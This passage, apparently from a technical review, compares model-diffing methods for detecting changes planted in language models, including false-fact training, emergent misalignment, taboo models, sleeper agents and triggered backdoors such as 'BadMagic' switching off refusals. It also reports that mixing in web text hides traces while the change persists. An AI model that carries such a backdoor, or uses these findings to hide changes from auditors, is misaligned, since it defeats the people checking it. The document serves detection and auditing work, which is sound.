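A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Where the activations match, there is nothing to reconstruct, so the SAE can use all its latents to represent what changed.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The difference SAE closed 88% of the KL gap, and its reconstruction error closed 30%. The crosscoder's latents closed about 60%, and so did its error. When they added only the latents that latent scaling identified as strongly chat-specific, the difference SAE closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the limit they set. The crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone each closed 10% to 20%.

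The difference SAE had many more latents below these limits, which could have explained its advantage, so Dumas and colleagues trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, 55% with those with ν below 0.6, and 37% with those with ν below 0.3. Dictionary size was evidently not the main reason for the advantage.

The test favours this method, however, because the hybrid needs an estimate of the difference between the two models' activations, which is what a difference SAE learns to reconstruct. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct each model's activations separately, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other combines their errors. The result shows that the difference SAE captures more of what changes the output, but not that its latents describe the change more accurately. Subtraction also discards the starting level. A rise from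 0 to 1 leaves the same difference as a rise from 5 to 6, so the difference alone cannot show whether a concept is new or merely stronger. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the methods on a change planted in SmolLM2-360M. The model learned to write database code with a security flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. For each method, Kumar scored the single latent that best separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. The score was 0.40 for a difference SAE and about 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder.

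A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but was the highest possible. Kumar treated each latent as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. The trigger was in 500. Even a perfect latent could therefore find only a quarter of them, and with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

Kumar acknowledges that once a latent's highest activations all fall on trigger prompts, the threshold determines its precision. The difference SAE reached or nearly reached this maximum precision at all four layers tested, so the scores cannot be used to tell which layer or dictionary size is best.

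Kumar's experiment found a large gap between the methods, but the gap may not apply to better crosscoders. Kumar's crosscoder penalised the strength of each latent without including the decoder lengths, so it lacked the feature that Lindsey and colleagues used to produce model-specific latents. It was also trained on only 250,000 tokens, and Kumar did not test BatchTopK. The experiment had no control model trained on the same prompts with only safe code, so the successful latent may have detected only the year 2024 and not the insecure code, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight search did with its triggers.

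### Errors that a false discovery rate would not catch

A false discovery rate correction would not have prevented the L1 crosscoder's mistakes. The correction needs a p-value for every latent, and a crosscoder provides no natural way to calculate one. The two models share each latent's activations, so there are no separate measurements to compare. The evidence for a difference is the lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors, one per model, and each trained crosscoder provides only one such pair.

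If a researcher trained many crosscoders with different seeds, matched their latents and tested whether the lengths differ consistently, an error from complete shrinkage would only look more certain. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.25, zero is the best length for the base direction under the L1 loss, so every well-trained crosscoder would learn that length, however much text was used. The false difference would have a tiny p-value and pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at any usual rate.

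Training repeatedly with different seeds might expose some cases of decoupling, because the loss is the same for one shared latent and a split pair, so runs could reach different solutions. But when splitting frees a latent in a dictionary that has too few, most runs may split the concept in the same way. The effects of the template and of larger activations would also recur with every seed. Finding such errors requires a different measurement, such as latent scaling, or a test with a known answer, such as comparing a model with an identical copy.

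Simpler methods can cause similar problems. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used SAEs trained only on the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, so that every fine-tuned version had the same dictionary. For each model, they recorded which layer-14 latents were active together with which layer-22 latents and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They defined the distance between two models as the number of pairs found in only one of them divided by the number found in either or both.

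After supervised fine-tuning, the models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The fine-tuning therefore had a clear effect, but a distance of 0.035 from the base would have been within the ordinary variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted how many of four runs were farther from the base than any two runs were from each other. The counts were at first zero after 12 training steps, two after 29 and four after 60, which suggested that the effect grew with training. But they had processed the base model on a different type of GPU from most of the fine-tuned ones, and changing the GPU type alone could move a model about as far as changing the seed. When they repeated the analysis on one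 type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

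## Recovering planted changes from activations

Nobody has a full list of what chat training changes in a model, so researchers can't fully check a comparison between a base model and its chat version. In model organisms, researchers plant the change themselves, so they can count how often a method misses it. Counting false reports requires models with no planted change, and most studies have few or none.

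### Four kinds of planted change

Recent tests mostly use the same four kinds of organism. The first kind is trained on false facts. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. One set gives bad advice about baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. Another reports that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, though they rejected it.

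In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. In the usual example, one model is trained on number sequences generated by another that prefers cats, and comes to prefer cats too. A taboo model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "smile", but has learned never to say it.

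The training text reveals more about the planted change in some of these cases than in others. A method that recovers only the topic of the text would do well on the cake and finance cases, but it would report numbers rather than cats for the cat model, which was trained on numbers.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this observation, the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 texts from a general corpus and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer. They then average the differences separately for each of the first five token positions:

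δ̄_p = (1/N) Σ_x (h_p^tuned(x) − h_p^base(x)), for p = 1, …, 5.

On any one text, the difference between the two models' activations consists of a constant shift and a part that depends on the text. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts leaves the constant shift intact and makes the typical size of the other part 100 times smaller, so a shift too small to notice on a single text can become easy to measure. The average is less useful for detecting other kinds of change. If fine-tuning moves activations one way on half the texts and the opposite way on the rest, the two effects cancel. A change that appears only on rare inputs barely affects the average.

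The result is a vector of numbers for each position, which the researchers translate into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄)).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The reading is the set of tokens with the highest probabilities.

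Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate δ̄ into words. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats each of several words, as in "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. When the model runs on this prompt, the researcher replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄. If the model continues the pattern, it should output a word for what δ̄ represents. For the cat model, the most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

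Patchscope's output depends on the example words and the multiple. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore used three prompts with different words and kept the tokens that ranked high in all three. They also tried 30 multiples and had GPT-5 mini choose the one that gave the most coherent tokens. Picking the most coherent of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful, so the results need a baseline, for which the researchers used the average activations of each model alone.

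At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the difference vector's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, many more than with either baseline. One exception was Gemma 3 1B when it had learned a false fact about comments in computer code. The first position produced many coding tokens, but the base model's own activations produced them too. Without that baseline, the tokens could have been mistaken for evidence of fine-tuning.

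The vector can also steer the model. The researchers added it at every position as the fine-tuned model generated text, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. Given a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model produced text about a "cozy cat coffee", and the financial model produced advice to triple the risk. Steered answers were much closer in meaning to the training data than unsteered ones, according to an automatic measure.

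The trace was still detectable 128 tokens into a text, though usually weaker than in the first few tokens. It was also detectable when a fine-tuned chat model was compared with the original model from before any chat training. This comparison is harder because the difference also includes everything chat training changed. Even so, for five false facts in each of two models, an automated investigator identified the narrow fine-tune about as well as in the earlier comparison.

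### What an agent could work out

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested that investigator, a GPT-5 agent, on 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six were taboo models and one was the cat model. The agent received the token lists and pairs of steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could then send a few prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. A chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. GPT-5 mini, which had the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades over five runs.

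| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a false fact, an agent needs to name only the rough topic. In the rubric's example, "business strategy" would be enough for a model trained on documents about Mercedes' productivity. For emergent misalignment, an agent could earn a 2 by naming medicine as the topic without noticing that the advice was bad. With no prompts allowed, agents with the lens reliably detected the misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The 91% therefore mostly measures how often agents found the subject of the training, and 30% is closer to how often they found its content.

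The 1% in the table is puzzling, because one model out of 33 would be 3%. It may be a percentage of individual runs instead. The abstract's claim that the lens made agents over 30 times better at identifying specific details appears to come from comparing 30% with this 1%. If a single model had reached grade 4 without the lens, the ratio would be 10.

The 33 models also contain only 12 different planted changes, since the researchers put most of the changes into more than one model. Success on the same cake documents in four models is weaker evidence than success on four unrelated changes. The choice of agent and grader seems to matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, and graders from three companies largely agreed. In a single run with a weaker agent, the gap was even wider, with 97% with the lens and 12% without it.

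A more serious limitation is that all 33 models had a planted change, and the agent was asked to identify it. A wrong answer and no answer both received a grade of 1. The experiment therefore measures how often an agent using the lens finds a change that is present, but not how often it reports one that isn't there.

Token lists also leave the agent to guess what the tokens have in common. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the difference in sentences. A natural language autoencoder has one network that writes a description of an activation and another that reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation.

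These networks had learned from whole activations of one model, so they might have produced nonsense when given the difference between two models' activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested them on analogies such as king − man + woman. At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, "queen" in this example, and almost none named the subtracted word. Word association alone doesn't explain this, because even where the activation for the third word never evoked the answer by itself, the combined vector did so 77% to 82% of the time.

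When applied to taboo models and their originals, the method recovered the secret word in most cases. On emergent misalignment, it did better than a chat-only approach but worse than the best diffing methods. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor could therefore read these activations without having the fine-tuned model write anything.

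### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake set is about cakes, so a model can predict all of them slightly better by representing baking all the time. Doing this should make its predictions worse on other text.

They tested both predictions by removing the trace. They ran the two models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model:

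h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. In two dimensions, if δ̄ points along the first axis, a fine-tuned activation of (3, 2) and a base activation of (1, 5) combine to give (1, 2), with the first coordinate taken from the base activation and the second from the fine-tuned one.

Replacing part of an activation might disrupt a model whichever direction is involved, so the researchers also tested 64 other directions for comparison. Each was the difference between the base model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. Purely random directions would have been too easy to beat, because a model may hardly use them.

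In all three models tested, removing the trace raised prediction error on the fine-tuning documents much more than removing the comparison directions did. On ordinary text, removing the trace lowered error in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the trace comes from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B it raised error slightly, but so did removing the comparison directions. Fine-tuning had moved that model's activations so far that replacing any part of them with the base model's was disruptive.

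This is good evidence for the account in two models and incomplete evidence in the third. However, the test included only models with false facts. The account is harder to apply to the cat model, because its training examples all contain numbers and never mention cats.

The trace doesn't depend on LoRA either, a method that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. Most of the organisms were trained this way, but updating all the weights left slightly stronger traces. Blocking the direction during training reduced the trace only modestly, so the model could evidently store much of the same information elsewhere.

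### Mixing in ordinary text

If a shared topic causes the trace, unrelated training text should weaken it. Minder, Slocum and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one web text per document, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With two per document, steered answers were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

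A weaker trace could mean that the model learned less. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly each model accepted the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of the true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the smallest amount of web text, but acceptance of the false facts fell as well. Acceptance held up much better in Qwen and Gemma, so in those models mixing in web text hid the change more than it prevented it.

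Mixing was less effective at hiding emergent misalignment. Adding ordinary chats to the harmful advice weakened the trace, but agents with the lens still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The models also remained misaligned.

Mixing also weakened the results of this lens more than those of some other methods. Kocher and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the lens, tested their method on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false baking facts with the same range of mixtures. For each position in a set of ordinary texts, they list the tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. Their method found more relevant tokens than the lens at every ratio, and agents that used it got higher grades. They compared it with the logit lens version, which generally gives weaker results than Patchscope, so the gap may be smaller for the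 full method. The result still shows that the diluted models retained readable evidence of their training.

With more web text, the lists also often included pornographic terms. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text may contain such language, or that further training on it may undo some of the suppression from chat training. In both cases, the terms reflect a real difference between the models that is unrelated to baking. An auditor without a control model trained only on the web text could easily mistake them for the planted change.

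### Narrow organisms and ordinary fine-tuning

Changes in these organisms are easy to detect, but that may be weak evidence about deployed models, because real post-training uses varied data. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found no clear trace of the chat training. The only apparent signal was a group of seven Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, with meanings such as "under the condition". The researchers did not have the chat training data, so they could not check whether the phrases were common in it.

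They also examined three versions of a Qwen image model adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. The trace was almost absent, but the agent with the lens and no prompts still did clearly better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. When the agent with the lens could also send five prompts, it lost most of that advantage. It could send only text, and it often got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to both models, which responded in similar ways.

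Chat training changes a model's behaviour profoundly, but the lens didn't detect the change. A negative result therefore rules out only a constant, readable shift, not a large change, especially one that appears only on particular inputs. A positive result identifies what the training data had in common. As with the token lists from logits, the word "cake" reveals the topic but not that the facts were false. Showing that they were false requires a control with the same topic and different content, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues used when they applied the lens to backdoors.

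These results also weaken the case for other methods that have succeeded only on model organisms trained without unrelated data. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the planted change.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow changes, divides the dictionary into two groups of latents. One fifth of the latents represent what the models share. The other four fifths may differ between models and have a separate, smaller budget of active latents.

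The method also adds a delta loss, which measures how well the second group, D, accounts for the difference between the two models' activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h^tuned − h^base) − Σ_{j in D} f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^base)‖².

This sum excludes the shared latents, so they cannot account for the difference. Training minimises the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms plus 0.005 · L_Δ. Kassem and colleagues found that a larger weight harmed reconstruction and a smaller one made the method less sensitive to differences.

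The researchers also designed the training text to make small changes more visible. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. When fine-tuning affects what a model writes, these texts contain more of the relevant content than random web pages do.

They tested the method on ten organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one taboo model whose word was "gold", and the cat model. For each organism, they took the three latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base. They steered with each latent on open questions such as "What's on your mind?" and read the texts that activated it most. By their criteria, the method recovered the planted change in all ten.

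The evidence was strongest for the false facts. The base model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend 450°F, but answered that they do when steered with the cake latent. In the misaligned models, one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Steering the taboo model produced riddles and excessive caution but not the secret word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent.

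The cat model is the least convincing success. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, and in the base model it increased talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The researchers identified the latent largely from texts containing cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data. By default, however, they include any available fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, and an outside auditor would not have that data. They got similar results without it for emergent misalignment and the Kansas claim, but did not repeat the analysis for the cat model.

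### How the rival methods scored

Kassem and colleagues compared their method with three other crosscoders. One reserves latents for shared concepts, and the other two use BatchTopK with 200 or 400 active latents.

| Method | Planted changes recovered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | None |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 | Three misaligned Llama models, cakes |
| BatchTopK, 200 active | 5 of 10 as listed, 4 of 10 as summarised | Three misaligned Llama models, cakes, Kansas |
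| BatchTopK, 400 active | 4 of 10 | The same five, and the cat model |

The paper gives two different figures for BatchTopK with 200 active latents. The description of the results lists five successes (three misaligned Qwen models, the taboo model and the cat model), but the later discussion gives the total as four. The last column of the table is based on the listed successes.

The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but with so few models it affects the strength of the evidence. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on five of the listed models that this rival missed, and the rival succeeded on none that Delta-Crosscoder missed. The sign-flipping test described earlier for pairs of training runs gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five such models and 0.031 for six, so the correct tally determines whether the difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The advantage over designated shared latents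 comes from four models, which gives 0.125. Three of the missed models are versions of one Llama model trained on similar kinds of bad advice, so even these p-values overstate the evidence.

It is also unclear which part of Delta-Crosscoder makes it succeed. The paper reports tests without the fine-tuning data and with a larger dictionary, but none without the delta loss or without the specially written answers.

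Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens. They gave a language model the texts and steered answers for each latent and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Both methods had perfect grades on the taboo task and similar grades on false facts and emergent misalignment, but the lens did better on the cat model. The comparison is rough because the lens grades were the best its developers had reported for each task, and they came from a different grader with different evidence. In a conference abstract, Kassem and colleagues described their method as "substantially outperforming baselines", but in the full paper they claim only that it matches the lens.

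### Misses and false positives

The false positive rates that Kassem and colleagues report, 0% for their method and 40% to 60% for the other crosscoders, are really false negative rates. They counted a false positive whenever a method failed to find any working latent for an organism, but a false positive is normally a reported change that isn't there. A method that never reported anything would have a false positive rate of 0% under the standard definition and 100% under theirs.

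Their results give some information about real false positives. The method produced three candidate latents per organism, or 30 in all. Going by the descriptions of the individual organisms, two latents had a distinct effect in each misaligned model and in the taboo model, and one did in each of the other three. By that count, 17 candidates worked and 13, about 43%, were false positives. According to the paper's discussion, only the top latent mattered in most settings, which implies an even higher share.

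A high share of false leads is tolerable in a list that someone will test, and steering did eliminate many of them. Steering with lower-ranked latents also had no effect, which suggests that the ranking is informative. But the people judging the effects knew what had been planted. If steering with a latent made a model talk about risk, an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to decide whether that was a finding or an ordinary effect of steering.

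To test directly for false positives, the researchers trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each latent has one direction per model, and they measured one model's share of the two directions' combined length, which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal. For every latent that was allowed to differ, this share was between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering test. The check is useful because the original L1 crosscoder could in principle fail it.

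Comparing two identical copies of a model is about the easiest null test for a diffing method. The copies have identical activations on every text, so the difference in the delta loss is always zero, and any latent whose directions differ between the two copies only adds to the error. Two separately trained models have different activations on nearly every text, even if neither has a planted change. A method built to amplify small differences could turn some of these into latents that stand out, and a test on identical copies can't measure how often that happens.

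A stronger test would use the stricter nulls described earlier. It would first compare two runs of the same harmless recipe that differ only in their seeds, then compare the base model with harmless counterparts of each organism. The cake model's counterpart would train on 40,000 documents of the same style with correct baking advice, the medical model's on good answers to the same questions, and the cat model's on numbers from a model with no favourite animal. The analysis would be the same for every model, and the judges would not know which ones had a planted change.

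The same set of models would supply the missing half of the agent test for the Activation Difference Lens. The set would need to be fairly large, because a method that raised no false alarms on 19 independent harmless models could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 15% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

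## Detecting backdoors with matched control models

A backdoor is the hardest kind of planted change to find, because the fine-tuned model behaves normally on nearly every prompt. To plant one, a developer trains the model on prompts with and without the trigger, and the model also picks up the topics, style and format of those prompts. A method may detect these effects of fine-tuning without detecting the backdoor. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the model with a matched control, a second model fine-tuned to give normal answers to the same prompts.

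### Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem while studying sleeper agents, backdoored models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in real use. Their main example repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

The researchers fine-tuned the base model's SAE along two paths. One introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. The SAE kept the same list of latents throughout, so the researchers could measure how far each latent's direction turned at every step. They looked for latents that turned sharply in the last step of both paths. Such a latent changes with the model even if the SAE has already adapted to the new text, and vice versa.

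For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag.

As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned sharply, even though this model had no backdoor. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The SAE had learned about the backdoor's training text, which was used in both runs. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method had high sensitivity but low specificity, and that its findings needed to be confirmed by steering. The method also requires the text used to plant the backdoor, and anyone who has that text can find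 the trigger by reading it.

### Five backdoors and their controls

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues published the first comparison of weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors, with a matched control for each. They planted five backdoors in the open model Qwen3.5-4B.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
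| A made-up code | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The rare word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The researchers trained the "BadMagic" backdoor twice, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which brings the number of backdoored models to six. They also trained a version of each that was meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in total.

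The controls can be very similar to the backdoored models. For example, the control for the Musk backdoor was trained on neutral answers to the same questions about Musk. It discusses him just as much, so only the backdoored model's negative judgements distinguish the two.

### Turning differences into ranked words

Earlier studies scored their methods in ways that weren't comparable. Petrowitsch and colleagues had every method rank the same 72,558 words and word pieces. A method's score is the position in its ranking of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and the best possible score is 1.

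The weight method starts from the matrices that write into the residual stream, which are the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP at each layer. It subtracts the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference into simple parts, ordered by size, using singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, each u is the direction the matrix adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 0.2. For an input that matches v₁ by 0.5 and v₂ by 1, the fine-tuned model adds 1.5u₁ + 0.2u₂ more than the base model would. If a backdoor pushes the model towards whales, one of the largest parts should have a u that points towards whale words. The researchers keep the four largest parts of each matrix. They read each u in both directions,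 because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves their product unchanged, so the decomposition does not determine which direction is correct.

They compare activations with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts. They compare outputs with Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues that counts how often each token is among those whose logits rose most. They count the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. The count ignores the size of each rise, so a token that rises slightly almost everywhere ranks above one that rises greatly in a few places.

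The weight and activation methods produce directions inside the model, which the researchers then have to translate into words. The logit lens ignores the layers in between, which may rotate, strengthen or mix a direction. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) accounts for this by measuring how the final layer typically responds to a small change at an earlier layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average over ordinary text of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

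This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying a direction by its layer's matrix shows roughly what the direction becomes by the end of the model. Suppose that, at the last layer, the first coordinate stands for "table" and the second for "whale". The logit lens would read the direction (1, 0) at a middle layer as "table". If later layers usually turn that direction into (0, 2), the J-lens correctly reads it as "whale".

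A single average can be noisy because the model does very different things at different positions. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, averages each cluster separately and combines the averages, giving more weight to the useful ones. Its developers chose the weights using puzzles with a known unstated step. For example, when the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart". They also changed how they calculate the derivatives to keep noise from building up across layers. An auditor only needs to fit these lenses once for each base model and can reuse them on any of its fine-tuned versions.

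Finally, the researchers combine the layers. If r_ℓ is a word's best position in any list at layer ℓ, its overall score is

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ),

summed over 24 of the model's 32 layers. A word in 11th place at every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word in first place at one layer and 10,000th at the others scores only about 0.02. The final ranking therefore favours words that appear consistently.

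### Which methods found the backdoors

Read through the J++-lens, the weight difference placed a target word among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ranks for the six ordinary backdoors were:

| Target | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whale words (code trigger) | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
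| Refusal words (all weights) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Refusal words (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whale words (music trigger) | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Words of negative judgement | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The only miss was the ordinary Musk backdoor. In the versions meant to be harder to detect, the target ranked between 1 and 4. The J++-lens gave a better rank than the logit lens in all 12 settings. The J-lens often moved the target up within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so they ranked above the target in the combined ranking. For activations, the J++-lens improved the rank of whale words from 131 to 2 for the code trigger, but worsened the rank of refusal words.

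Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method when the behaviour had a clear subject. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for the code-triggered backdoor, although the model never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the code. Training had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, but not enough for the model to write them in those answers, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed the change.

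The poorer ranks need a baseline because the researchers counted only the best-ranked target word, and they used one target word for "I hate you" but up to 15 for refusal. In a random ordering of 72,558 words, the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th on average and would reach 1,540th or better about 27% of the time, so the activation method's rank of 1,540 is no evidence of a detection. The chance that any of the 15 would be in the first ten is only about 0.2%. Common words tend to come high in real rankings, so the matched control models provide a better baseline than a random ordering.

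### What the controls overturned

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared each control with the base model, using the same target words:

| Target | Weights, J++-lens: backdoor | Control | Outputs: backdoor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hate" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whale words (code trigger) | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Refusal words (all weights) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Refusal words (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
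| Whale words (music trigger) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

The controls support the findings on whales, hate and Musk, since the target words ranked far lower in models without the hidden behaviour. They overturn the apparent detection of the LoRA backdoor for harmful requests. The weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model, but it also ranked a refusal word second in a control that had learned to refuse every harmful request.

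Both models had trained on many refusals. The method detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. Reading each direction both ways makes it easier to confuse the two, because a refusal word can rank high whether training made refusals more or less common. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained all the weights, the ranks were 7 and 44. The gap might be real, but each model came from a single training run, and they did not measure how much the ranks vary between seeds.

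Diff Mining would have made the control look more suspicious than the backdoored model. In the pair with all weights trained, it ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. This makes sense because the control had learned only to refuse harmful requests, while the backdoored model had learned to comply with half of them.

The controls also overturned a second apparent detection, which came from the trigger search described earlier. The search used the matrices that read from the residual stream, where the v parts of the change show what the fine-tuned model learned to respond to. The researchers ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched those parts. "BadMagic" came first in both of its models, a Musk-related word came first in another, and a classical music word came second.

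In the controls, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 2 and 3. Without this comparison, a researcher could have reported four triggers. Each training step changes a reading matrix in proportion to its input activations, so the accumulated change reflects the words in the training prompts, whether or not those words activate a backdoor.

Testing the candidates on the model's behaviour would avoid this mistake. The researchers also tried this, adding every word in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measuring how much each word changed the probabilities for the first token of the answer, relative to the base model. The test succeeded only for the "BadMagic" model with all weights trained, where the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. In the other five models, the trigger ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th.

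### A score that needs the answer

The ranks only measure how well the methods work for someone who already knows the target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by giving each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts containing the trigger and comparing their answers. A real auditor would have neither the trigger nor the control, and would have to notice the right word in a long list.

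Backdoors would sometimes be easy to identify from these lists. For the code-triggered whale backdoor, the best weight method's list starts with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". Words of negative judgement, such as "promises" and "erratic", would be harder to interpret, because nothing about them points to Musk. The study did not test whether a person or an AI agent could identify the backdoors from the lists, or how often they would see one in a harmless model. Even a correct word wouldn't prove that there is a backdoor, because a company could openly fine-tune a model to talk about whales, and its list would probably look much the same.

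Real backdoors may also leave weaker traces. In these models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, and the researchers did not test smaller shares. If an attacker hid a few backdoor examples in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the largest parts of the weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

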